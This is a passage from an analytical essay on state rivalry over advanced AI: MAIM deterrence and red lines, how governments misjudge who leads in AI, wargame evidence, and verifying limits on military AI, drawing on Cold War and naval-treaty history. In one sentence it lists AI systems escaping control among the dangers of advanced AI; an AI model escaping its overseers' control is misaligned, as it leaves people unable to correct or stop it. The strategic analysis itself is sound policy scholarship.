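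Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO countries would never shoot one down. Schelling similarly suggested that a state that cannot respond to every small violation may still benefit from a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable".

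How well this works depends on what the rival is unsure about. Suppose one rival is certain that one of its next 20 steps will bring a response, but doesn't know which. Another thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is a bluff, and has the same beliefs as the first if the threat is real.

| Steps already taken without a response | Chance that the next step brings one, if the threat is certainly real | The same chance, if it may be a bluff |
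|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 20% | 4% |
| 19 | 100% | 4.8% |

A state that threatens to respond can benefit when its rival is unsure where the line is, but it is worse off if the rival doubts that there is a line at all. If the rival gains 1 from each step and would lose 25 from a response, it should stop once the chance that the next step brings a response is above 4%. A rival that is sure there is a line but doesn't know where it is never starts. A rival that suspects a bluff takes about fifteen steps, because each one that passes without a response makes a bluff look more likely.

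The second kind of doubt is more serious for MAIM. Building a data centre is ordinary business, but launching missiles at one would break current norms. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM works only if the people who matter already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it.

Delaney and Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that a state could reveal its line by responding in stages. China would start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage rather than a nuclear attack on American power stations, and the United States would learn what China objected to while there was still time to negotiate.

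This argument is good for open responses but weaker for covert sabotage. If engineers blame a failed training run on a software bug, they don't know they have been warned. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can delay a project whoever is responsible, but it is useful as a warning only if the target knows who did it and why. A state that reveals its responsibility also makes it easier for the target to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja support vague lines by citing the American threat of a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks. Wildeford and Delaney note that this threat could equally deter China from sabotaging American AI.

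Iran's nuclear programme shows that a state can draw a line across a gradual process. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. Analysts took the line to mean roughly 250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, about enough for one bomb after further enrichment, and Iran kept its stock below that. International inspectors regularly published the size of the stock, so both governments could tell how close Iran was to the line. But Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, after an agreement limiting its programme had broken down, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

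### A one-in-four chance

Delaney later tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work. He assumed that the United States leads in AI and China makes the threats, and he broke the argument into three steps.

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
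| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. The same numbers imply a 42% chance that China carries out attacks serious enough to cause the delay, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. In that last case, the United States might move its AI work to protected sites and continue, or retaliate. On Delaney's figures, there are about two unresolved confrontations between nuclear powers for every three cases in which the threat leads to restraint.

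These probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them affect the total. If each of the three steps had an 80% chance, the total would be 51%, and at 50% each it would be 12.5%. Delaney doubts the second step partly because there is no red line, but also because China would fear escalation and might expect to catch up anyway.

Delaney also argues that MAIM suits a middle range of speeds, where a decisive advantage takes months or a few years to emerge. If American AI improved very quickly, China might not notice in time to act. If it improved very slowly, China would have no clear moment to attack and no strong reason to, because the American lead might never become large enough to justify it.

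A six-month delay could be significant, even for such a dangerous operation, because Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was only about six months behind. If capability were doubling every two months, a six-month delay would erase an eightfold lead. A commenter defending MAIM under their article adds that stealing a model could also count as maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two states without destroying anything.

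Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a rival's AI project. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any exercise. A handful of games provides only weak evidence, but the results resemble what has happened between states in cyberspace.

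### What cyber strategists gave up on

For much of the 2010s, American officials hoped to deter cyberattacks with indictments, sanctions and threats of harsher retaliation. Foreign hackers kept stealing weapon designs and personnel records and interfering in elections. Hardly any of these operations was serious enough on its own to justify a war, but together they did a great deal of damage.

In 2017 the political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued that deterrence was the wrong strategy for cyberspace. They reasoned that because states' networks are always connected, their hackers are constantly operating against each other, so there is no period of calm for a threat to preserve. US Cyber Command adopted a similar view in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement". Its teams would continually disrupt opponents' operations, including inside foreign networks, rather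 than wait for an attack bad enough to punish. During that year's congressional elections they reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts.

The United States still threatened to punish cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack, so the untouched power grid is weaker evidence for MAIM than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. That vague threat may have deterred an enormous attack, but it did not stop thousands of intrusions below that level, and a gradual AI build-up also consists of steps below it.

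Persistent engagement has a mixed record. In 2020 investigators found that Russian hackers had used SolarWinds software to break into the networks of American government departments. In 2023 and 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had gained access to networks in the energy, water and transport sectors, apparently to prepare for a future conflict. Nobody knows how many more operations would have succeeded under the old approach. Supporters think constant contact teaches rivals which limits to respect, while critics worry that each side will mistake the other's defensive operations for attacks. So far these exchanges have not led to open war between the major powers.

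Applied to AI, persistent engagement would mean interfering a little all the time, as the teams in Abecassis's exercises did. A state would not need to decide which of its rival's steps went too far. But the rival would probably interfere too, which could cancel the effect. Suppose the leader is twice as capable as the follower and both double their capability every six months. If sabotage slows only the leader by 20%, the follower catches up in two and a half years. If it slows both by 20%, the leader stays twice as capable.

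A government can usually clean up a hacked network, but it may not recover from falling behind in a technology that speeds up its own development. Continual interference could also make AI systems less trustworthy. Delaney notes that a state might refuse to use its own models for sensitive military work if a rival merely claimed to have tampered with them.

### Protection in place of threats

Mazarr thinks the search for a line rests on a mistaken view of the danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years of testing and production before many of them yield a practical advantage. In that case, there would be no single moment when one state became able to dominate the rest. The bigger danger would be a growing number of separate harms, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, attacks on infrastructure, or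 AI systems escaping control. Destroying another country's data centres would do little about most of these.

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI progress and its risks, and would invest enough to avoid falling far behind. The most important is resilience, by which he means preparing society to function during disruption as well as dispersing and protecting data centres.

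Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because the superpowers stayed at peace as long as neither could gain by striking first, while MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent.

Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War for their AGI Rideout strategy, whose name recalls nuclear forces built to "ride out" an attack. They want the United States to make the AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons appear. The strategy neither tries to slow AI down nor depends on predicting how quickly it will progress.

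Both proposals rely mainly on deterrence by denial, so each backup power supply or protected site helps a little. A defender can respond to a rival's small improvements with small ones of its own, and the two governments don't have to agree on what would be going too far. Researchers at RAND add that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition.

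Resilience conflicts with MAIM, however. A rival that can disable five sites can stop a project housed in five data centres, but can disable only a tenth of one spread evenly over fifty. Mazarr sees this protection as the purpose of spreading out, while Hendrycks and Khoja think spreading out could signal a bid for dominance, because it takes away the rival's means of stopping one. A rival that shared their view might attack before the new sites were ready, so the logic of preventive war applies here too. The danger would be smaller if both states became more resilient at about the same pace.

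Protecting data centres also would not stop a rival from pulling ahead if AI begins to speed up its own development. Mazarr accepts that his assessment would change if a single profound threshold appeared. He expects leaders on both sides to see that progress is gradual and uneven and to stay calm, but he warns that their perceptions will matter at least as much as the reality.

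## How could states misjudge who is ahead?

Two states can fail to find a settlement simply because each overestimates its own chance of winning. In the earlier bargaining examples, both sides knew the true odds. Now let q₁ be the first state's estimate of its own chance of victory, q₂ the second state's estimate of its own, and c₁ and c₂ what a war would cost each of them as a share of the prize. The first state will accept no less than q₁ − c₁ and the second no less than q₂ − c₂. If these two demands add up to more than the whole prize, no division satisfies both:

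q₁ + q₂ > 1 + c₁ + c₂

If two states accurately estimate their chances of winning a war, the estimates add up to 100%, and because both would lose something by fighting, there is always room for a deal. Suppose the odds are even and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize in a war. If each state overestimates its chance of winning by 12 percentage points, it expects to win 62% of the time and demands at least 52% of the prize. Together they demand at least 104%, so they can't agree. If each overestimates by only 8 points, each will accept 48%, and a deal is still possible.

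Political scientists use the term mutual optimism for cases where both rivals expect to do well in a war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made this idea central to *The Causes of War* (1973), arguing that wars usually begin when rivals disagree about their relative strength. One objection is that a sensible leader should learn from the enemy's confidence, because a rival that prefers to fight may have secret weapons. In 2007 Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay showed that, in a broad class of models, fully rational states that reason this way do not go to war out of mutual optimism, as long as either side can still choose to settle. Real leaders, however, often dismiss the enemy's confidence as bluffing or foolishness.

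A state that overestimates its rival will demand less today, which makes a settlement easier, but it may also join an arms race or start to fear that its own position is collapsing.

### How big an error does it take?

An error about AI can cause a war in this way only if it makes a state misjudge its chance of winning. Suppose a state's odds of winning (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal its relative effectiveness raised to a power m. A state that is 20% more effective than its rival then has odds of 1.2 to 1 if m is 1, and about 2.5 to 1 if m is 5. The table assumes two equal states and lists how far each must overestimate its own relative effectiveness before no settlement is possible.

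| Cost of war to each side, as a share of the prize | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 30% | 300% | 100% | 32% |
| 50% or more | No error is large enough | No error is large enough | No error is large enough |

Two states that expect any war between them to be nuclear can badly misjudge each other's AI and still prefer almost any settlement to fighting. If they instead expect a limited war fought mostly with drones, in which each would lose little, an error of a few percent could be enough to make them fight.

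### Why AI is hard to compare

A government can judge whether it is ahead in military AI by several measures, which may give conflicting results. Computing power is the easiest to estimate, because chip makers report their sales and satellites can photograph data centres. But one state may use the same amount of computing power much more efficiently than another.

Public benchmarks compare models directly, but models with similar scores can differ greatly in how often they complete long tasks. Suppose one model gets 96% of steps right and another gets 98%. On a 50-step task, the first will finish without an error 13% of the time and the second 36% of the time. Developers can also tune their models to do well on popular tests.

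The best models may not be public. Anthropic's recent acceleration became clear only when analysts included the models the company keeps for its own use. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps writes that developers' most important progress lies in datasets, private code and private computing clusters, so outsiders have no equivalent of a missile count for comparing them.

A country with better models may still have a weaker military. Horowitz considers technological leadership "less than half the battle" for military power, because armed forces also need the right strategy, doctrine and plans for using the technology. One state could lead in models while its rival led in trained operators and working links between sensors and weapons.

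The effect on the battlefield matters most and is the hardest to know in advance. Before the 1991 Gulf War, some forecasts of American casualties ran into the tens of thousands, but fewer than 150 Americans died in battle. In February 2022, many Western analysts expected Russia to take Kyiv within days. In both cases, analysts had a good idea of how many tanks and aircraft each side owned but misjudged how well the armies would use them.

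These uncertainties compound. Suppose a state's advantage is the product of five factors, such as its computing power, the efficiency of its algorithms, the share of its AI used for military work, how widely its forces use AI, and how skilfully they use it. If an analyst is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is a factor of about 2.5. The table assumes the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

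| True lead | Chance that the analyst ranks the wrong state first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 46% |
| 1.4 times | 35% |
| 2 times | 22% |
| 4 times | 6% |
| 8 times | 1% |

If capability doubled every year, a state six months ahead would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. With a lead that small, an analyst would name the wrong leader more than a third of the time, but would be unlikely to miss an eightfold lead.

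### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 were wrong by a wide margin. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket that October to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies had to estimate how quickly the Soviet Union could build more of these missiles.

| American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
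|---|---|
| December 1957, for mid-1958 to mid-1959 | Up to 10 prototypes |
| August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| September 1961, for that time | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later accounts of the true number in 1961 | About 4 |

The larger forecasts of Soviet missile numbers described what Soviet industry could produce if its leaders chose to, but politicians often treated them as predictions of what it would produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy did. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

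American Corona satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and by the following autumn the photographs had largely settled which country had more missiles. The missile gap favoured the United States, which then had several dozen intercontinental missiles and about 80 Polaris missiles on submarines.

The error encouraged an American build-up but did not cause a war, partly because Americans had overestimated their rival rather than themselves and so had no reason to expect an easy victory. But when American officials publicly described the true balance in October 1961, they exposed Soviet weakness, which historians often list among Khrushchev's reasons for secretly sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

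States could misjudge who is ahead in AI for longer than they did with missiles. Missiles were relatively easy to assess because satellites could photograph them at their launch sites, but satellites cannot photograph a better training method.

### The surprise over DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best public American models at mathematics and coding and apparently cost much less to develop. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a report that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by R1, as were many leading American developers.

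DeepSeek had published a detailed paper on V3, the model underlying R1, about a month before it released R1. Those who were surprised by R1 had either missed this evidence of DeepSeek's progress or given it too little weight.

Some observers then overcorrected. Many news reports said DeepSeek had needed only about $5.6 million, but that figure covered only the final training run of V3, not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips. Anyone who compared the figure with an American company's whole research budget would have greatly overestimated Chinese efficiency. DeepSeek had narrowed the gap, but in 2025 Wildeford and Delaney still put China about six months behind.

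### Four problems of observation

Arnold uses the case of DeepSeek to question mutual assured AI malfunction, since a state must recognise a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. The first problem he raises is that chips, computing power and data centres may be poor indicators of progress. New algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data can matter as much, and they are harder to see.

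Progress may come in spurts, too quickly for spies to report it and governments to respond. The work is also spread across many organisations, including at least a dozen American laboratories and several in allied European countries. Spying can make a crisis worse, because a government that finds an intruder in a laboratory's network may be unable to tell whether they came to monitor the project or to steal the model.

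Arnold thinks China can currently assess American AI more easily than the United States can assess Chinese AI. Security at American laboratories is lax, while China's government can watch its own citizens more closely and has close ties to leading Chinese companies. But Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which lets Americans examine them. If Arnold is right, American estimates of Chinese AI are likely to be worse than Chinese estimates of American AI.

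States can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Or they might miss a new architecture that needs few chips. Even good analysts can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that one in twenty large build-ups is a real bid for dominance, and that analysts recognise 90% of the real bids but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless build-ups. About two-thirds of their alarms will be false.

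AI Frontiers warns that a state could spread false information to make its progress look slower and so avoid sabotage. Khrushchev, by contrast, wanted Americans to think he had more missiles than he did. A company seeking investors may also exaggerate its progress. A government therefore can't correct for deception by always adjusting its estimates in the same direction.

The problem of speed would be much less serious if AI advanced gradually. Arnold's worst case is a breakthrough that leads to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, but a rival would have many chances to notice a lead that takes ten years to build. The other three problems remain no matter how slowly AI advances.

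### Hype, then too little trust

States can also misjudge their own AI, because armed forces may trust a new technology too much at first and too little later. Horowitz calls the period of too little trust a "trust gap".

Militaries can trust new technology too little. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature by the start of the American Civil War, but leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loaders, which probably hurt their army's performance. More recently, a survey found that soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

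Horowitz focuses mainly on accidents in nuclear forces, but the same cycle could distort estimates of who is ahead. Suppose two equal armies each overestimate their own AI-enabled effectiveness by 30% and judge the other's correctly. With war costs of 10% each and m equal to 2, each expects a 63% chance of victory, and they cannot agree on a settlement. If one has reached the trust gap and underestimates itself by 20%, it expects only a 39% chance, and a settlement is possible.

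Mutual optimism requires each army to be more optimistic about its own AI than about the enemy's. General enthusiasm for AI isn't enough, because an army that overestimated both sides' AI by 30% would still get the ratio between them right. A general may naturally be more optimistic about their own side's AI after watching many successful demonstrations of it and only reading about the enemy's.

Gradual progress might help states judge who is ahead. Horowitz notes that some products, such as DVD players, never went through a hype cycle. Such technologies tend to improve slowly and steadily, so expectations can rise with them. Gradual progress does not guarantee realistic expectations, since AI has attracted much hype despite improving fairly steadily. But military users who work with a tool every day should learn its limits sooner than politicians who read about it.

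Education may help too. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to be overconfident in it, while those with more knowledge and experience were less likely to trust it blindly. Slight distrust can even be useful, because an officer who has some doubt about a good warning system is more likely to check a false alarm.

### What happens in exercises

Nobody has observed a real crisis over who is ahead in advanced AI, so researchers have asked people to act one out. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, each group plays the Principals Committee, the president's senior national security advisers, and advises the president on a crisis. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The two-hour sessions total more than 1,400 player hours, which is an average of about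 13 players per run.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence agencies that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

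The players had to judge China's schedule and the company's claim that its model was AGI without a reliable way to test either. The schedule might have been unrealistic, and the company had an obvious interest in making its claim. Many discussions returned to how the government could learn what AI systems at home and abroad could actually do. Players also wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage.

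Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players' views of this advantage also influenced how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but might make relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

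Everyone in the exercise saw the same scenario, so different facts cannot explain these disagreements. Some came from different values, since two people with the same forecasts may still weigh the danger from China against the danger from AI differently. But Predd and colleagues also found that players disagreed about how much time they had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently. Two officials could therefore read the same intelligence report and disagree about whether the rival was a year from AGI or had already reached it.

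Another game, Intelligence Rising, covers a longer period of competition. Usually four teams, representing governments and technology companies, decide how to develop and use AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the games that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers also found that companies often emphasised safety to governments while giving it less priority internally, which would make it harder for governments to judge the companies' progress and its risks.

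These wargames provide evidence about how informed people reason, but only weak evidence about how often states would attack. Players face no real danger after ordering a strike, and the designers decide how powerful AI will become. A War on the Rocks review of wargames that claim to be analytic found that most had not adequately measured statistical significance, accounted for errors and biases, or run enough control games. They typically had few runs and uncontrolled variables.

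Six runs of an exercise are too few to estimate precisely how often similar groups would choose to attack. If all six groups had attacked, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 54% to 100%, and if none had, it would be 0% to 46%.

### Is a long period of ambiguity the main danger?

Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states know the technology may transform power but are unsure what their rivals have, intend and would tolerate. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less secure. If states can't tell a defensive programme from an offensive one, each may assume its rival's is offensive.

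She concludes that faster development could be safer, as long as the main governments and companies can follow each other's progress. AGI might then help stabilise relations by simulating how a crisis could escalate and how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Rivals would need to share some assumptions and testing methods, but not a single system.

The case for speed depends on how much a race would raise the yearly risk of war. If twenty ambiguous years each carry a 1% chance of war, the total risk is 18%. A five-year race would carry less total risk only if its yearly risk stayed below about 3.9%. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition does make each year more dangerous, because developers cut corners. He points out that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes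 held models back for many months. Better testing methods may explain part of the change.

Kreps's argument relies on transparency at least as much as on speed. She admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. A fast race might shorten the ambiguous period but also increase the ambiguity by making governments more secretive.

Her own historical example also suggests that transparency matters. She describes 1945 to 1962 as a time of deep uncertainty and repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. The uncertainty persisted even though the atomic bomb had arrived at the beginning of that period and the hydrogen bomb by the middle. Satellite photography reduced the uncertainty about missiles, and forces that could survive an attack made the remaining errors less dangerous.

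If military advantage from AI grows continuously, uncertainty about who is ahead may never end by itself, because no single moment would show everyone who had won. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, but armies could still be unsure of their relative standing after that, as each kept improving its models and finding new uses for them. In that case, rushing towards AGI would not resolve the uncertainty, and states would need better ways to observe each other. Kreps suggests tracking computing power and energy use.

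### When beliefs matter more than facts

Karl Mueller's emphasis on leaders' expectations makes sense because a government decides whether to attack before it knows the outcome, so even a false belief can start a war. Chinese studies that describe China's missiles as vulnerable to American AI can therefore influence policy even if they exaggerate the danger.

States can most easily misjudge capabilities that nobody has used. A secret cyber weapon or a system for tracking submarines might work perfectly or fail completely, and its owner may not know which. In Ukraine, by contrast, both armies see every week what drones can do, so neither can stay badly wrong about them for long. A state preparing for its first war with AI-enabled forces could therefore misjudge their strength much more than a state already fighting one.

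Facts also matter more once a crisis is over or a war has begun. An army that overestimated its software will discover this in battle, and a government that spent years preparing for a breakthrough that never came may revise its forecasts. The danger is that a state will act on a mistaken belief before anything corrects it, and may not be able to undo the action.

### Can uncertainty make states careful?

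A leader who is unsure how well an attack would work may prefer to wait. Horowitz suggests that uncertainty about AI could make armed forces more careful about where they use it. Burdette and Demelash, the RAND researchers who studied preventive attack, think uncertainty could either add to the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is.

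Which effect is stronger should depend partly on whether leaders know how poor their information is. Suppose a state assumes that the odds are even, give or take ten points, and its analysts then report a 62% chance of victory. If the analysts are typically wrong by twenty points, the state should move only a fifth of the way towards their estimate, to about 52%. Two states that reasoned this way could agree on a settlement, even if taking their analysts' reports literally would rule one out. Mutual optimism comes from placing too much confidence in bad measurements, and an intelligence service that admits what it doesn't know can help prevent it.

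Uncertainty about whether an attack would succeed encourages a state to wait, but not knowing how bad the future will be if it does nothing can encourage it to act now. A government that sees a 5% chance of losing its deterrent next year may not be reassured that the estimate could be wrong, since the true figure might be 20%. A secure second-strike capability reduces this worry about the future because it makes the worst case less plausible.

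### Do errors about small gaps matter?

If AI brings only a small advantage, it may not matter much which state has it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that the perceived risk of escalation is unlikely to depend on the balance of AI capabilities. The analyst in the earlier table named the wrong leader 46% of the time when the true lead was 10%, but with m equal to 2, that lead would raise a state's chance of winning only from 50% to 55%. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by going to war, both could believe they held this lead and there would still be a wide range of settlements they would both accept.

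A 10% error can be dangerous when the expected costs of war are low and small advantages tend to decide the outcome. In the table of errors, when costs were 2% and m was 5, overestimates of 2% by each side were enough to be dangerous. Leaders can also magnify a small error by assuming that the gap they perceive will grow. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is 10% ahead may tolerate the gap, but one who expects the rival to gain another 10% every year has a motive for preventive war.

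Errors also matter more when AI is improving faster. If capability doubles every twelve months, a state that misjudges its rival's position by three months misjudges its capability by about 19%. If capability doubles every two months, the same three-month error means misjudging capability by a factor of 2.8. If progress speeds up, an intelligence service that was accurate enough during years of gradual progress could become dangerously inaccurate, even if its estimates are off by no more months than before.

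## Can limits on a gradual advantage be agreed and verified?

States could make such errors less dangerous by agreeing to limit their military AI and letting each other check. An agreement would also save both sides the cost of racing. But neither will hold back for long unless it expects to find out in time if the other cheats.

### How much cheating is too much?

Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for the Reagan administration, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this standard, inspectors can miss violations that don't matter militarily. How good they have to be depends on how quickly a cheater gains an advantage and how long its rival needs to respond.

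The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses a similar standard with specific numbers. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Where a state holds separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within about a month, because turning it into a weapon might take only weeks.

The acceptable amount of cheating can also depend on how far both sides are from a threshold. In the earlier missile example, a state deters an attack if 200 of its missiles survive, and each attacking missile destroys half a missile on average. If a treaty allows each side 400 missiles, a cheater that hides even a few extra could leave its rival with too few. If the treaty allows 1,000, the cheater would have to hide more than 600 to do the same. The superpowers could accept imperfect checks partly because they had far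 more missiles than they needed.

With a continuous advantage, a small violation brings only a small gain. Suppose a state secretly makes its forces more effective than a treaty allows, adding 1% of the permitted level each month, and inspectors visit once a year with an even chance of noticing. On average they will notice after two years. If the other state needs another year to respond, it will face forces 36% more effective than the treaty allows. It could offset that advantage with 17% more units under Lanchester's square law, or 36% more under his linear law. Fairly loose checks might therefore be good enough, as long as the gains don't compound. If the forbidden work doubled the cheater's capability every six months, it would be 64 times as capable after the same three years.

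A limit is hard to define when the advantage grows gradually. If a treaty allows 1,000 missiles, an inspector who finds 1,001 has proof of a violation. Military AI has no unit that inspectors can count like missiles or weigh like plutonium. If inspectors can measure the quality of a targeting system only to within 20%, they cannot show that a state has exceeded a limit by 10%.

Even a clear breach may not bring a response. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty limiting missile defences did not allow one. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, NIPP (2026), argues that Washington typically avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. This would be even more tempting if each violation were small and open to argument.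 Patience is not always a mistake, though, since the Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

### Tons of warship and numbers of missiles

Governments have limited continuous quantities before. Naval power depends on guns, armour, speed and crews, which have no common unit. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the five leading naval powers chose to limit weight, which they could at least define and estimate. They capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers.

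| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The negotiators had to invent a measure, "standard displacement", which meant the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel or reserve boiler water. They also had to decide which ships to count, and settled on carriers and any other warship that weighed more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than eight inches. A navy could build as many ships within those limits as it liked.

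Navies responded by building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns. A conference in 1927 failed to limit them, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 did. That treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan designed a torpedo boat just below that weight and gave it the weapons of a much larger ship. One of these boats, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

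Some of Japan's cruisers were also about a tenth heavier than the treaty allowed. This cheating hardly affected the balance of naval power. Japan did far more damage by announcing in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that governments could verify the limits on capital ships through espionage, without sending inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so spies and naval attachés had plenty of time to notice one.

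Satellites made it possible to verify limits on missiles. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile silos and limited launch tubes on submarines. It did not limit warheads, which satellites could not see. The United States went on to replace single-warhead missiles with 550 Minuteman III missiles carrying three warheads each, which added 1,100 warheads without building new silos. The Soviet Union then put up to ten warheads on each of its largest missiles. This shift in competition from missiles to warheads made striking first more attractive, because one warhead could destroy a silo that held several.

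Neither side could see how many warheads the other's missiles carried, so the next treaties used rules based on missile type. SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979 but the US Senate never approved, treated every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if either side had ever tested that type with them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and limited the total to 6,000 on each side.

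A treaty that cannot cover everything can leave out what is less dangerous. START, for example, deliberately undercounted the weapons on bombers. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry more than a dozen bombs. Most American bombers with cruise missiles counted as ten, although the treaty let them carry up to 20. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack, so the negotiators were content for competition to shift toward them.

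### Why inspections can make a state less safe

Arming is puzzling for the same reason as war, because both sides could save money by agreeing on the likely result without it. Coe and Vaynman argue that the obstacle to such an agreement is the military information that inspections would reveal. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view because a state could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors in.

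In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, k its cost, and G what the cheater gains from success compared with being caught and punished. Let τ be the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded, and S the value that an agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, an agreement can hold if

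[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left-hand side is the reward for complying, multiplied by the chance that cheating is exposed and the reward is lost. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The table assumes that λ is 10% and k is 1.

| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Value saved by the agreement (S) | Chance of detection needed in each period (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 39% |
| 50 | 20 | 11% |
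| 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 50 | 10 | 33% |
| 50 | 5 | 78% |

Much weaker monitoring can be enough if cheating on an AI agreement gains a state less than secretly building a nuclear arsenal would, as in the second and third rows. However, a race over small advantages may also do less harm, so both sides have less to gain from an agreement. In the last row, cheating gains only half as much as in the first, but the agreement needs twice the chance of detection because neither side would lose much if it collapsed.

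An agreement also has to be safe for the state being inspected. Suppose two equally strong rivals would each lose 10% of a prize by fighting, and one of them holds 45% of it. That state is content, because it could expect only 40% from a war. If its inspectors then learn enough about the other's defences to raise its chance of victory from 50% to 58%, it can expect 48% from a war and has a reason to demand more. If any monitoring good enough to catch cheating also shifts the balance this much, no agreement can work.

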